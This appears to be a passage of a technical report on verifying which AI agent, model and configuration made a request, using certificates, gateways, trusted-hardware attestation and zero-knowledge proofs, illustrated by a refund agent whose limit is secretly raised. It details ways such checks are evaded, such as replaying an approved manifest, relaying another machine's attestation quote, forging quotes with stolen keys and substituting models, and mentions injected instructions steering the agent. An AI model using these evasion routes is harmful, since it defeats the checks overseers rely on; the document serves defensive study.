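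A certificate authority, the organisation that issues the certificates, must confirm that an authorised platform made the request for the named owner and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's name. It must also check that the listed capabilities follow the spelling rules, but it does not have to check that they are right. In the payment company's case, the authority would therefore have checked the owner carefully but might not have checked whether the description of the agent is accurate.

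The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. Sharif submitted this one as an individual, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It expires on 26 January 2027. The "Standards Track" label on its first page reflects Sharif's hope for the draft. The text also gives two different identifying numbers for the block of agent data, so programs that followed different pages would fail to recognise each other's certificates.

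Official guidance is at an early stage too. In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the centre asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter company systems and act with little supervision. The centre plans to build a demonstration from commercially available products and write a practical guide from it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

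The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of its authors. The centre has since released a summary of the responses, and it invites further comments on a rolling basis on the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Checking a request in four phases

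Once copy B has a certificate, the payment company has to check it whenever a request arrives. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives a four-phase algorithm for this, and the company refuses the request if any phase fails.

1. **Chain.** The payment company starts from an issuer it trusts and checks each signature down to copy B's certificate. It also checks that no certificate in the chain has wider limits than the one above it.
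2. **Capability hash.** It hashes the manifest of tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. **Constraints.** It checks that the agent may use a credential as sensitive as the one this request needs.
4. **Revocation.** It checks that the issuer has not cancelled the certificate.

The paper reports a verification time of 97 microseconds on a laptop, which covers only the signatures in the first phase, at about 33 microseconds each. A chain of five took 163.6 microseconds. Comparing two finished hashes takes less than a nanosecond.

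A complete tool call took about 0.62 milliseconds longer, mostly because of writing a log entry. A typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters. But the breakdown of the added time doesn't include the revocation check. If the payment company has to fetch the certificate's status over the network, that step will probably take longer than all the others combined.

The published algorithm also doesn't check whether the certificate has expired or whether the sender holds the private key. Any real deployment would need both checks. Copy B's certificate is not secret, so anyone who has seen it can send it with a request. The payment company must also check that copy B's key signed this particular request, and that nobody is replaying an old one.

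### Who supplies the manifest

The second phase compares two hashes. One is in the certificate and is covered by the issuer's signature. The payment company computes the other from a manifest. The algorithm takes the manifest as an input without specifying who supplies it, but the obvious candidate is the agent.

Suppose copy B's tool entries include the refund limit. At three o'clock, after the shop has raised the limit, copy B requests a $1,500 refund and attaches the morning's manifest. The signatures are valid, and the hash matches because this is the manifest the laboratory approved. The agent may use the payment credential, and nobody has revoked the certificate. All four phases pass, but the payment company has confirmed only that the shop still has a copy of the approved manifest.

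The privacy-preserving version of the scheme has the same weakness. In this version, the agent hashes its own list of tools and proves that the result matches the signed value without revealing the list. A dishonest agent whose tools have changed can still compute the proof from the old list, so the paper's statement that any change of tools invalidates the proof is true only of an honest agent that hashes its current tools.

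A gateway, a separate program that all of the agent's tool calls must pass through, can close part of this gap. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* demonstrates one in about 520 lines of code. It caught all five attacks tried on it, including an added tool, a tool with replaced code and a forged certificate. It caught each attack in less than 165 microseconds and added an average of 120 microseconds to a call.

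The gateway receives each tool call, so it doesn't need an honest manifest from the agent. If the agent calls a tool for discount codes and that tool isn't on the approved list, the gateway blocks the call, whatever the agent has declared. This only works if the agent has no other route to its tools. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the tools' passwords and keys only to the gateway.

The payment company is already a gateway for refunds. If copy B's certificate includes the 200-dollar limit, the payment company can check each requested amount against that limit and refuse the 1,500-dollar refund without a fingerprint of the agent. This is a much stronger check than a matching hash, and designers should prefer it wherever the verifier can see the quantity being limited.

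But a gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. It can't detect that the shop has rewritten the system prompt or switched to a cheaper model, because those changes show up only in which permitted calls the agent makes.

The gateway also has to be outside the control of whoever might cheat. If the shop runs it, the shop can reconfigure it as easily as it can reconfigure the agent. It still protects the shop against a hijacked agent, but it gives the payment company little protection. A gateway run by a cloud provider is more independent of the shop, but the provider's own controls then need checking. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout argues that when Amazon or one of its rivals supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls, customers still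 need ways to test whether the controls work.

### Shared, copied and stolen keys

All these checks assume that only copy B can sign with copy B's key. This is plainly false when copies of the agent share a key. It is also false once someone duplicates the key, but nobody notices because the original stays where it was and both holders produce equally valid signatures. An administrator can even duplicate the key by accident, by saving an image of copy B's machine while it is running and starting a second machine from that image.

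The standard defence is to have a separate device or service generate the private key and never release it. The agent sends it data to sign and gets back a signature. Sharif recommends keeping agents' keys in security chips or similar hardware. HKU SPACE's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, a setup guide for Amazon's agent service, describes a cloud version. The customer keeps the signing key in Amazon's key management service and exports only the public key. An access rule restricts signing to requests that come through AgentCore's identity service.

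A non-exportable key can't be copied, but it can be misused. An intruder who takes over copy B can't take the key away, but can request signatures for as long as the intrusion lasts. The shop can misuse the key even more easily, because after it changes copy B's limit, the altered program runs in the same place with the same right to request signatures. The key ties a signature to a place and an account. To tie it to a particular build, something must check the program before letting it use the key, and trusted hardware can do this.

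### Signed web requests and borrowed names

Most websites that deal with agents today have no certificate to check. They have only the user-agent string, a name that a program sends with each web request, and any program can send any name.

DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, sent requests to 698,214 reachable websites under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's agent uses. Every site could have detected the impersonation, because OpenAI publishes the network addresses that its genuine requests come from. DataDome's *AI agent identity crisis* reports that 79.7 percent of the sites let the request through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8 percent stopped it.

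The result shows that few sites verify the name, but many may have let the request in without relying on the name, because a public web page is open to almost any visitor. The test did not measure how many sites would have accepted an order or a payment from the impostor. But impostors do use these names. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's agent and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. Nearly 2.4 percent of the requests under the name PerplexityBot were fraudulent.

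Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the IETF, replaces the bare name with a signature. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and the agent's software signs each web request with the matching private key. The website then checks the signature, and an impostor without the private key fails this check. Biometric Update notes that the protocol verifies an agent's provider but does not establish whether the user authorised a particular action.

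Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the instance either. A provider can use one key for millions of running copies, so a website that receives two signed requests can't tell whether they came from the same copy, or which model or system prompt produced them. The payment company could use Web Bot Auth to turn away outsiders posing as the shop's agent, but copy B would pass both before and after noon.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

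If the issuer checks the fingerprint only when it issues the certificate, a later change can go unnoticed until the certificate expires. With a lifetime of *L*, the longest possible exposure is *L*. The average is *L*/2 if the change is equally likely to happen at any moment. Suppose copy B handles ten refunds an hour, day and night:

| Certificate lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Refunds during the longest exposure | Certificates per copy per year |
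|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 21,600 | About 4 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 240 | 365 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 10 | 8,760 |

If every refund reached the new 2,000-dollar limit, each would exceed the approved amount by 1,800 dollars. The total excess could reach about 38.9 million dollars with a 90-day certificate and 18,000 dollars with a one-hour certificate.

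Sharif's draft suggests certificate lifetimes of 1 to 24 hours for agents that perform a single task, 7 to 30 days for agents that work in sessions and 90 to 365 days for permanent agents. The refund agent would be in the last group. That seems too long for an agent that pays out money, and the laboratory is free to choose a shorter lifetime.

These figures assume that the issuer checks the fingerprint again at each renewal. Sharif recommends automated renewal, but an automated issuer might require only a signature from the existing key. Copy B could then renew every hour for a year with its new limit, and so could a thief with a copy of its key. The exposure depends on the time between fingerprint checks, however often the issuer renews the certificate. Since nobody can inspect an agent by hand 8,760 times a year, short lifetimes require evidence that a machine can produce and check.

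Revocation deals with problems that somebody has noticed. If the shop discovers at nine in the morning that someone has stolen copy B's key, it tells the issuer, which cancels the certificate before its expiry date. The older method is a revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that the issuer publishes at intervals. If it publishes once a day, the thief may have until the next morning. The delay has three parts:

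exposure after discovery = time to report + time to publish + time the verifier keeps using an old answer.

An online status check shortens the last two parts. The payment company asks the issuer about one certificate and gets a signed answer. Sharif recommends that issuers update these answers within 60 seconds of a revocation and that verifiers check at every interaction, because a revoked agent can do a lot of damage between two checks. The agent can also fetch a recent signed answer and attach it to the request, so the payment company doesn't have to contact the issuer. The payment company then needs to limit how old an attached answer can be, because otherwise the thief could keep attaching one from before nine o'clock.

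Online checks add a new point of failure. When the issuer's server is down, the payment company must either refuse every agent or accept some whose certificates may have been cancelled. Sharif also proposes a "kill switch", an address that tells the platform to halt the agent immediately. If the platform can't reach the address, it must treat the agent as revoked. This is the safer rule for payments, but it lets anyone who can knock the address offline stop the agent. The switch also works only if the platform obeys it. If the shop runs the platform, the switch can stop a hijacked agent, but a dishonest shop can ignore it.

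With one-hour certificates, the issuer can decline to renew, and the stolen key becomes useless within the hour without any list or status check. But an outage at the issuer that lasts longer than an hour stops every agent it has certified. The draft also allows the machines' clocks to differ by up to five minutes, which is negligible over 90 days but adds as much as a twelfth to a one-hour lifetime. For the refund agent, a lifetime of a few hours combined with a status check on large refunds would be a reasonable compromise.

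## Measuring the running system with trusted hardware

Some processors can produce this kind of evidence by recording the software that a machine loads into a protected area of memory and signing the record with a key that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to access. Checking such a record from somewhere else is called remote attestation. It could strengthen the weakest step in issuing copy B's certificate, where the laboratory had to find out what a machine the shop controlled was running.

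### Protected memory on processors and GPUs

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read and alter the memory of every program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor blocks outside access to a region of memory and usually encrypts it, so that even the cloud provider's operating system can't read it.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists the main designs for servers. Intel SGX protects selected parts of a program, so developers must split the program. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Such a confidential virtual machine suits the refund agent better because the shop can move the harness and all its libraries into it unchanged.

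Most of a large model's computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory is outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU with a confidential mode that cloud companies have adopted, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. The GPU signs a report about its firmware and settings. The confidential virtual machine checks this report and then sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link. The report doesn't identify the model, since the GPU runs whatever the virtual machine sends it. Evidence about the weights has to come from the software in the virtual machine.

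### From loading to a signed quote

In the self-hosted version of the refund agent, the laboratory could now check copy B in five steps:

1. **Measurement.** While the virtual machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before running it, and the processor keeps the results in measurement registers.
2. **Challenge.** The laboratory sends a fresh random number *n*.
3. **Quote.** Copy B generates its key pair inside the protected memory and passes the processor a value D = H(*n* ‖ *pk*). The processor returns a quote, which contains the registers, details of the platform and D, all signed with the processor's attestation key.
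4. **Appraisal.** The laboratory checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that D contains its own random number and copy B's public key, and that the registers equal the reference values it recorded for the approved build.
5. **Release.** The laboratory signs copy B's certificate. A key server could also release a secret at this point, such as the key to an encrypted model.

Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value R with

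R′ = H(R ‖ H(component)).

Each value therefore depends on everything loaded before it and on the loading order. A malicious program that starts late can add to the record, but it can't erase the entry that an earlier program made about it.

In the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call whoever appraises the quote the "Verifier" and whoever acts on the result the "Relying Party". The payment company is a Relying Party, even if it leaves the appraisal to someone else.

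| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | Copy B's virtual machine and the processor under it |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The laboratory |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved measurements | The laboratory, or a separate appraisal service |
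| Relying Party | Decides what to do with the result | The payment company |

The reference values must not come from the shop. If they did, the shop could build an agent with a $2,000 limit, supply that agent's measurements as the approved ones, and pass every check.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange the exchange. In the passport model, copy B sends its quote to the appraisal service, gets back a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, copy B gives its quote to the payment company, which forwards it to the service and waits for an answer.

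The choice matters because the payment company has to answer quickly. Sakurai timed an extra check that took 5.2 milliseconds and added 36 percent to the time for verifying a TDX quote, so the verification itself took about 14 milliseconds. Verifying an SGX quote through a remote Microsoft service took about 120 milliseconds by the same calculation. Neither figure includes the time needed to produce the quote. The passport model, with a short-lived certificate as the passport, is the practical choice for ordinary refunds. The payment company could ask for a new quote before a large refund.

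The random number proves only that the processor signed the quote after the challenge. The measurements in the quote may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. For example, a quote that copy B produces at three in the afternoon describes the software it loaded at nine in the morning.

### Getting the agent into the registers

A genuine quote is of little use if the registers don't cover the agent. Intel TDX has one register for the first code in the virtual machine and four more that software can extend. The table below lists what each register holds, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, and the last column applies this to the refund agent.

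| Register | What goes into it on Google Cloud | Changes to the agent that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware, the first code to run | None |
| RTMR0 | Configuration of the firmware, including hardware tables and Secure Boot settings | None |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader | None |
| RTMR2 | Operating system kernel and its command line | Only those that show up on the command line |
| RTMR3 | Anything that software in the virtual machine chooses to add | Whatever the shop's start-up program measures |

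By default, then, the shop could rewrite the harness, the system prompt and the refund limit and still get the same five values.

RTMR3 is the obvious place to record the missing parts. A start-up program could hash the harness, the prompt, the settings and the weight files, add the hashes to RTMR3 and then launch the agent. But the shop writes this program, and a dishonest shop could make it add the hashes of the approved files and launch different ones, as in the trick with the morning's manifest. One of the earlier registers therefore has to hold a measurement of the start-up program, because RTMR3 is only as reliable as the program that fills it.

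The shop can arrange this with a Merkle tree over the whole disk. It puts the start-up program, harness, prompt, settings and weights on a read-only disk, and puts the root of the tree on the kernel's command line. The kernel then checks every block it reads from the disk against the root. RTMR2 covers the kernel and the command line, so this one register now depends on every file the agent loads from that disk.

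To raise copy B's refund limit at noon, the shop now has to build a new disk and restart the virtual machine, which changes RTMR2. The restart also destroys copy B's private key, which existed only in the protected memory, so the altered agent needs a new certificate and the laboratory refuses to issue one. This assumes that the approved software gives the shop no other way to change the limit. If the software allows remote logins, or fetches the limit from a database on another machine, the shop can change it without changing any register. The laboratory has to look for such weaknesses before it approves the measurements.

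AMD's SEV-SNP hardware covers less of the system. It has a single launch measurement, which on Google Cloud covers the virtual firmware and the starting state of the virtual processors. The kernel and everything after it are recorded only in a virtual security chip, whose measurements Google Cloud describes as attested by software instead of hardware. Here the payment company would have to rely on Google's software, as well as AMD's hardware, for measurements of everything that distinguishes one agent from another.

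### DigiCert's demonstration

DigiCert, which sells certificates and attestation services, has shown the whole sequence on a working system. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a set of slides by DigiCert executive Trzupek, includes a log of the deployment. The system started a confidential virtual machine, generated a quote and recorded it in Rekor, a public log that people can add to but not alter. DigiCert's service then tied a measurement to a 90-day certificate, and a key server released the key that decrypted the model inside the protected memory. The last few steps took about a second.

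The log shows only one measurement going into the certificate, the value of RTMR0, which the software wrote into the field that normally holds domain names. DigiCert doesn't identify its platform, but if the registers have the same contents as on Google Cloud, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration. It doesn't cover the agent's code, prompt or weights, so two virtual machines of the same type could run different agents with the same RTMR0.

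DigiCert may well have checked more than that. Trzupek describes a service that compares the whole quote with reference values, and the heading for this step has "attestation hashes" in the plural, so the other registers may have influenced the decision to issue the certificate. As far as the log shows, a payment company that received the certificate could still check only the RTMR0 value.

DigiCert protects the weights separately. It hashes and signs them, stores them encrypted, and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. This protects the model's owner against theft, which is also how Birkholz and colleagues propose using attestation in machine learning. It proves less to the payment company, because a machine that can decrypt the approved weights may still run software that answers customers with another model. Only a measurement of that software can rule this out.

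According to another slide, a regulator will be able to compare the model's hash in the attestation with the hash of the version it approved. But the closing list of gaps includes the lack of a standard format for reference values for weights. Without one, the laboratory and each appraisal service have to agree privately on how to record an approved model.

These slides advertise a product, and the log's "OK" comes from DigiCert's own software. Outsiders can check what DigiCert recorded and when, because the entry in Rekor fixes both. But if a quote omits the agent, putting it in a public log adds no information about the agent.

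### One machine's quote presented for another

Suppose the shop runs the approved agent as copy C in a confidential virtual machine, and runs copy B, which has a limit of 2,000 dollars, on an ordinary server. The payment company sends copy B a fresh random number and asks for a quote. Copy B forwards the number to copy C, which returns a genuine quote containing it, and copy B passes that quote to the payment company. The quote has a valid signature, the fresh number and the approved measurements, and it accurately describes copy C.

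This is a relay attack, and the public key in D defends against it. The quote ties that key to the measured machine, and the payment company accepts only requests signed with the matching private key. Copy B can't sign them because that key is in copy C's protected memory.

The defence depends on what copy C's software does with its key, because the processor puts D into the quote without interpreting it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that in AMD's version, a valid quote can contain a public key even if somebody else also has the private one. The laboratory therefore has to confirm that the approved software generates the key itself, never exports it and signs only refunds that the agent has decided on. If copy C signs whatever arrives over the network, copy B can send it the 2,000-dollar request.

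TLS, the protocol behind encrypted web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides authenticate each other and agree on keys. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, note that the handshake establishes trust in a network name but not in the software and hardware behind it. When the refund agent's harness calls a hosted model, it needs to verify that the machine with the expected name is also the one running the expected software and hardware.

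*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the connection ends at a different machine from the one the evidence describes. An attacker's server accepts the connection, presents acceptable evidence, reads the request and forwards it to the genuine service. The harness gets the correct answer and no sign of the interception. To save money, an attacker could instead answer from a cheaper model.

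One way to mount this attack is to steal the private key that the quote endorses. If the service keeps that key for months, an attacker who steals it once can impersonate the service for as long as the evidence remains acceptable. Gu and colleagues instead tie the quote to temporary key material that the server creates for a single connection, and hold back the client's data until the check succeeds. With their design, one-kilobyte requests finished 57 to 66 percent faster than with an existing design that nests one encrypted connection inside another.

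In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) sort existing designs by whether the hardware signs its evidence before, during or after the handshake. The later draft by Sardar and colleagues covers seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. A formal analysis found that all seven allow relay attacks if the attacker has obtained the server's temporary private key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake and argue that the evidence must depend on a secret shared by the two ends of that particular connection.

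This is an individual draft, and some of its severity ratings are its contributors' own forecasts. But the main finding has an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-33697, and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI, one of the affected companies, reports the same conclusion about its own product in *TLS and TEEs*. Another, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

Most of this work assumes that the server is being measured, but the refund agent is the client when it contacts the payment company. *PRA-TLS* (2026) addresses that case with a key that protected programs can derive only on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's random number with this key, and another must decrypt it before the evidence counts. If an attacker forwards the challenge to a different machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

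### What a model provider would have to attest

In the hosted version, the provider has to supply a quote for its own machines that covers both the weights and the serving software.

The provider can keep the weights secret from both the laboratory and the shop. During its tests, the laboratory uses the provider's attested service and records the measurement of the weights given in the quote. It puts this value in the manifest in place of the model's name. If a later quote contains the same value, the same weights are loaded. This removes the largest gap in the hosted version's fingerprint.

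Somebody also has to check the provider's quote each time the harness connects. The harness can do this itself and refuse to send a complaint to any server with different measurements. If the harness runs in its own confidential virtual machine, copy B's quote covers the code that makes this check, so the payment company needs to appraise only that quote. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for network routers, in which a lead component gathers evidence from the others, but there the Verifier receives all of it.

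Large services complicate this by putting a gateway in front of their machines to spread the load. If the encrypted connection ends at the gateway, the quote from a machine behind it doesn't show who has read or redirected the request. Gu and colleagues explain that the client then needs a second layer of encryption that only the protected machine can remove.

Some companies already offer inference on attested machines. Gu and colleagues name Alibaba Cloud's Confidential MaaS, which uses confidential virtual machines and the two-layer encryption just described, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which relies on Apple's own chips and on public records of the software they run. Cocos AI lists Meta's Private Processing among services open to relay attacks, and Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's design vulnerable in September 2026. These services mainly advertise that the provider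 can't read the customer's data. A provider can deliver that privacy with a quote that covers the serving software but doesn't fix which weights it loads. The shop would therefore have to check what the quote measures before using it as proof of the model. If a provider offers no quote, the shop would have to rely on software methods or the model's behaviour.

### Physical attacks on attestation keys

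A quote is convincing only if nobody can extract the attestation key from the hardware. In 2025, three research projects, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that somebody with physical access to a server can defeat its memory protection. Intel acknowledges that the first two put SGX's attestation keys at risk. TEE.fail extended the attacks to newer machines, including those with TDX and SEV-SNP.

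Anyone with an attestation key can sign a quote with any measurements for an agent running on unprotected hardware. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements and that the quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine, so breaking the virtual machine's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

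The chip makers replied that their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel said it would not issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM, but pointed to a memory protection mode on newer processors that gives some additional defence against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD plans no mitigations, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and criticises all three companies for not making the exclusion prominent.

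That complaint seems fair. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks". A customer who read only this page would have a false idea of the protection they were buying. Sakurai doesn't expect a quick fix, because a fix would require changes to the memory encryption built into the processor.

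For the refund agent, this makes the machine's location part of the evidence. If the shop owns the server, it has a motive to forge a quote and the physical access to do it, so the payment company shouldn't rely on attestation alone. If the shop rents the machine from a large cloud company, an attacker would need help from somebody inside the data centre. But an ordinary quote doesn't show who has custody of the machine. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says that platform owners can show which machines are theirs.

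Several schemes provide such proof. AMD can give a cloud company attestation keys that identify the company as the source of a quote, and Intel has a format for owners to sign the identifiers of their machines. Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends this idea to all the main trusted hardware designs. The cloud company signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks that this identifier appears in the quote or in the chip maker's certificates for it. A key stolen from a machine in the shop's back room fails this check, because the chip maker's certificates tie the key to that machine's processor. The check adds about 5 milliseconds.

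This protection fails if the cloud company guards its machines badly or has its own reason to cheat. A model provider that runs its own data centre could forge quotes about its own models, and its signature on the list of processors would add no assurance. Attestation is stronger evidence when the provider rents machines from an unrelated company.

### Events that leave the registers unchanged

Even a genuine quote from a well-guarded machine describes only what the machine loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in copy B's harness and alters the program in memory, the registers don't change, so requesting a new quote every hour won't reveal the attack. Frequent quotes do reveal a restart with different software, as well as later additions if the software measures them.

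Injected instructions don't involve loading anything. They reach the model the same way as every other complaint, and the approved harness passes them on as it should. If the model follows them, the agent pays out money while its attestation quote remains valid, but only up to the limit the harness enforces.

The quote doesn't cover tools that run on other machines, just as the fingerprint didn't cover the email company's server. The email company could attest its own server and the harness could check the result, as with the model provider. That would identify the email software. A quote doesn't check the data a server holds, though, so a quote for the order database's server would not reveal that somebody had marked an unpaid order as paid.

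Sardar and colleagues warn against treating successful attestation as proof that an agent is under effective control. Attestation does not show whether the agent still has the authority to act, whether anyone answers for its actions or whether anyone can stop it. If at noon a shop withdrew copy B's permission to pay refunds but forgot to tell the payment company, copy B would still have the right software and key but would no longer be allowed to pay anyone.

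## Checking the computation by proof or by re-running it

Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and the physical security of the data centre, but there are two ways to check a refund request that don't rely on either. The shop can attach a mathematical proof that a particular program produced the request, or someone else can run the recorded inputs through the declared model and compare the results.

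### Proving which program ran

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that the approved program, given certain inputs, produced this refund request. For a program P with public inputs *x*, private inputs *w* and output *y*, the shop proves that

P(*x*, *w*) = *y*  and  Commit(P) = C_P.

The program commitment C_P works like a hash of the program, so any change to the code changes it. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing verification, no matter who owns the machine.

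A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) can produce such proofs for ordinary compiled code. It records every step the program takes and turns the record into a proof that each step followed correctly from the one before.

Lin and colleagues use a zkVM in BAID, their scheme that treats an agent's program as its identity. The agent's identifier combines C_P with a hash of its configuration file, the owner's identifier and a readable name. (C_P leaves out any tools the agent discovers while running.) The owner registers the identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed. The agent then produces proofs in three stages:

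1. **Operator.** The program compares a new photograph of the operator's face with a stored one, each reduced to 128 numbers, and proves that they are similar enough.
2. **Configuration.** It hashes the local configuration file and proves that the result equals the registered hash.
3. **Turns.** For each turn of the conversation, it takes the user's message and the model's answer, runs any tool the answer calls for, updates its record of the conversation, and proves that it did all this correctly.

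Each proof also includes a check of the previous proof. Turn 3 can't get a proof unless turn 2 had a valid one, so the shop can't drop a turn, repeat one or change their order. The payment company needs to check only the last proof. Lin and colleagues measured the following on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Stage | Running the program | Producing the proof | Size of the proof | Checking the proof |
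|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

Checking a proof takes less than the tenth of a second that the payment company can spare, though by turn 3 it is only just under that limit. Producing the proofs is slow, but a refund can wait a few minutes. If copy B handles ten refunds an hour with five turns each, producing proofs would take about 32 minutes of every hour. But the test programs ran for less than 20 milliseconds, so a full harness would probably take longer to prove.

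The proofs also grow by about 250 KB per turn, so a 20-turn conversation would need a proof of about 5.5 MB. The paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB for conversations of any length, which contradicts the paper's own measurements.

If the 200-dollar limit is written into the program, requiring a proof would expose the change made to copy B at noon. The shop still has the key, but it can't prove that the approved program requested a 1,500-dollar refund. The refund request itself has to be the proven output *y*, because otherwise the shop could relay proofs from an approved copy, as it could with a hardware quote.

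The protection is weaker if the limit is in the configuration file. The second stage proves only that the shop has a file with the registered hash, which could be an old copy no longer in use. The turn proofs would need to take the limit from that same file. Lin and colleagues link the turn proofs to the configuration proof, but they don't say that the conversation's starting state contains the file. The face check has a similar weakness, because the proof covers only the comparison of two sets of numbers. An intruder who had copied the stored set could submit it as if it came from a new photograph.

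### The model's answer comes from outside the proof

The language model isn't part of P. In BAID, the agent calls the model over the network, and the zkVM takes the answer as an input. To stop the shop from inventing answers, Lin and colleagues add zkTLS, which proves facts about an encrypted web connection. Inside the zkVM, the program checks the server's certificate, derives the connection's keys, decrypts the response and confirms that nobody has altered it.

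This proves that a server with a certain name sent the text, but not which weights the server ran, so a provider could still substitute another model. The proof would also have to reveal which model the shop asked for, because the same server may offer a cheaper one. In the self-hosted version, the server belongs to the shop, so proving it sent the answer adds almost nothing.

It is also unclear how much of this design the prototype covered. Lin and colleagues say they built a complete system, but in their evaluation they name no language model or server and give no separate time for checking the connection. The timings are good evidence that chained proofs work for small programs, but weak evidence that the scheme works for a real agent.

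*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes BAID as proving the model's entire computation in about 120 seconds. BAID's own text doesn't support this, and published times for proving a large model's computation are far longer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model normally makes one pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

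Providers can reduce the computation that proofs require by proving only a few answers, chosen at random. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to its model and, for each answer, also commits to the logits, the scores that the model gave to every possible next token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once the answers have arrived, the provider must prove how far the logits are from those that the committed model would produce in exact arithmetic. Rounding causes small distances, while a different model or heavily compressed weights cause larger ones.

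Guo and colleagues report that this reduces the service's throughput by less than 1 percent. They assume that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests to save money. That is reasonable for a provider cutting its computing bill, but not for an operator who wants a different decision for a handful of customers.

### Why the same settings give different answers

Checking an answer by re-running it takes far less computation than proving it. The harness is also simple to re-run, because ordinary code usually gives the same result from the same inputs. A language model often gives different results, even with its temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero.

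Re-running the same computation can give a different result because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from the left, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but it comes to 101 if the two small numbers are added first. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on how many other requests it is handling at that moment. The type of GPU and its software also affect the result. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and other customers' requests can affect which ones.

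Most of these differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that such mismatches are rare, but that the texts diverge after the first mismatch because each token depends on those before it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts.

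Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of addition. Some GPU programs add in the same order regardless of how many requests they are handling, which gives identical results on fixed hardware and software. *LLM-42* instead generates draft tokens with a fast process, recomputes them with a fixed order of addition, and releases them only after this check. A verifier with the same weights and setup could then treat a single mismatched token as evidence of a deviation.

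Repeatable output alone doesn't identify the model. The check in *LLM-42* uses the same model that wrote the draft, so a substituted model would pass too. The verifier has to re-run the computation on its own copy of the model.

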